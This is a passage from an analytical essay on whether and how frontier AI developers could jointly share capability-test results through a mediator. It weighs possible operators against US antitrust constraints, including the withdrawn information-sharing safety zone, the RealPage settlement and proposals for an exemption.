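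### Who could run it?

Even if nobody has to see the scores, someone has to choose the test, set the danger line, admit members and investigate suspicious reports. It can be hard to find an organisation to do this. When Boston wanted to study pay gaps using local employers' payroll data, a university agreed to collect the data but was unwilling to accept liability for a leak. The ODI, a British institute that studies data sharing, explains that secure computation offered a way to avoid this problem because nobody would hold the raw payroll data.

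The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that covers capabilities of concern, so it could probably start soonest. However, its members' representatives sit on its board, which makes it a weaker mediator. Secure computation would reduce the need to trust the Forum with scores, but the companies would still choose the rules for their own reports.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may create an alternative, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with its rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn earlier voluntary promises into specific standards and certify auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese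 account of The Information's story. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run its own capability tests.

A body that ran the same tests on every member's models would come close to a strong mediator, because it would depend much less on what developers reported, but Stan notes that the reports don't specify what enforcement powers it would have. The plan is based on FINRA, the self-regulator that American securities firms dealing with the public generally have to join. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel its members, under the supervision of a government agency. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but the plan stalled when a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration. If membership weren't legally required, a developer could leave when its results became embarrassing.

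Membership is another difficulty. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, weren't expected to be part of the first evaluations. If only the three founders pooled their scores, any two of them could work out the third's score from the total. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. In 2015, Markit, a dozen banks and a trade association agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle similar claims that they had kept exchanges out of the market for credit default swaps.

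Government institutes are more independent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models before release. They can compare results across companies without showing any company the others' data. They can also handle classified information, which matters for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But according to 李, some members of the companies' working group doubt that the American centre has enough resources for increasingly complex tests.

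Developers may also hesitate to give a government information that could lead to new restrictions. A law like the one that protects census answers could help by keeping test results from regulators. That law would be hard to defend for long, though, if it forbade an institute to warn anyone that a model was about to make a serious attack possible. But an exception for emergencies would cover exactly the results that developers most want to hide.

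### The withdrawn safety zone

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals may exchange information if the exchange doesn't harm competition, and courts usually judge this case by case. They look at what the companies share, how concentrated the market is and whether the information helps them coordinate prices or output.

For years, companies could look to a more definite standard. In the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages in healthcare, and other industries came to rely on it too. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if an independent party ran it and it met these conditions:

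- At least five companies contributed to each published figure.
- No company accounted for more than 25% of a figure.
- The data were more than three months old.
- Nobody could identify an individual company's data from the results.

A survey outside the zone wasn't automatically illegal, but it came with no such assurance. The conditions resemble the p% rule but add a delay, which protects competition because old figures are less useful for coordinating future prices.

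The six developers' average would have met the first two conditions, because there are six contributors and the largest score, 0.82, is 23% of the total. But a score of 0.9 among five scores of 0.2 would be 47% of the total and fail the second condition. The three-month delay would have ruled out most useful warnings.

The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. Officials argued that the guidelines were out of date, partly because modern software can extract useful information about competitors even from older, combined data. Developers that followed the old conditions today would have some evidence of good intentions, but no promise from either agency not to challenge their information sharing.

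### RealPage and the mediator's advice

RealPage, an American software company, collected confidential rents and lease terms from competing landlords and used them to recommend rents to each one. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that this let landlords avoid competing on price. RealPage reached a proposed settlement with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The terms barred its software from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and allowed it to train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

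The arrangement looks uncomfortably like the mediator in the theorems, which also turns rivals' confidential reports into private advice. The advice could push up rents without landlords seeing one another's data, so hiding the data would not have resolved the government's complaint. Differential privacy would not have resolved it either, because with thousands of leases, a little noise would hide any one landlord's figures while leaving the recommended rents almost unchanged.

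A mediator that told some developers to release and others to wait would create a legal risk, because its advice would limit how many products reached the market. Sharing evidence of a danger is easier to defend legally, especially if each company decides alone what to do about it. A cautious scheme would therefore leave out prices and launch dates and replace the mediator's advice with a warning. But it would also lose much of the theorems' benefit, since they depend on advice that forms an approximate equilibrium.

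Talk of a slowdown has already led to litigation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, reported on 21 September, in which plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development and say this could harm paying subscribers. The suit does not concern an exchange of test results. But successful plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so company lawyers have reason to be wary of any scheme that might lead several rivals to delay at once.

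### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill while it was under negotiation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The best argument for an exemption is that companies can't easily predict how a court will weigh a safety benefit against a delayed product, and this uncertainty discourages even useful cooperation. Congress has granted a limited exemption before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged technical details of cyber threats, but didn't protect price-fixing or agreements to divide up markets.

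Critics suspect the industry's motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call its request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest other ways to structure talks about safety. A leading company could benefit from a rule that lets it agree with its nearest rivals to slow down, particularly if the agreement also hinders newcomers.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One points out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. At least one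 expert would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a gradual slide into broader agreements.

The Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements are riskier than exchanging test results, so the Chamber experts' preference for ordinary law should apply even more strongly to a scheme that only shares warnings. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

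Several of the Chamber's experts recommend a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In their request, six developers could describe which test they would use, who would run it, what the computation would output and which commercial information they would exclude. A favourable letter would reassure them that the department didn't currently intend to challenge the arrangement, but it wouldn't bind the courts or prevent customers from suing.
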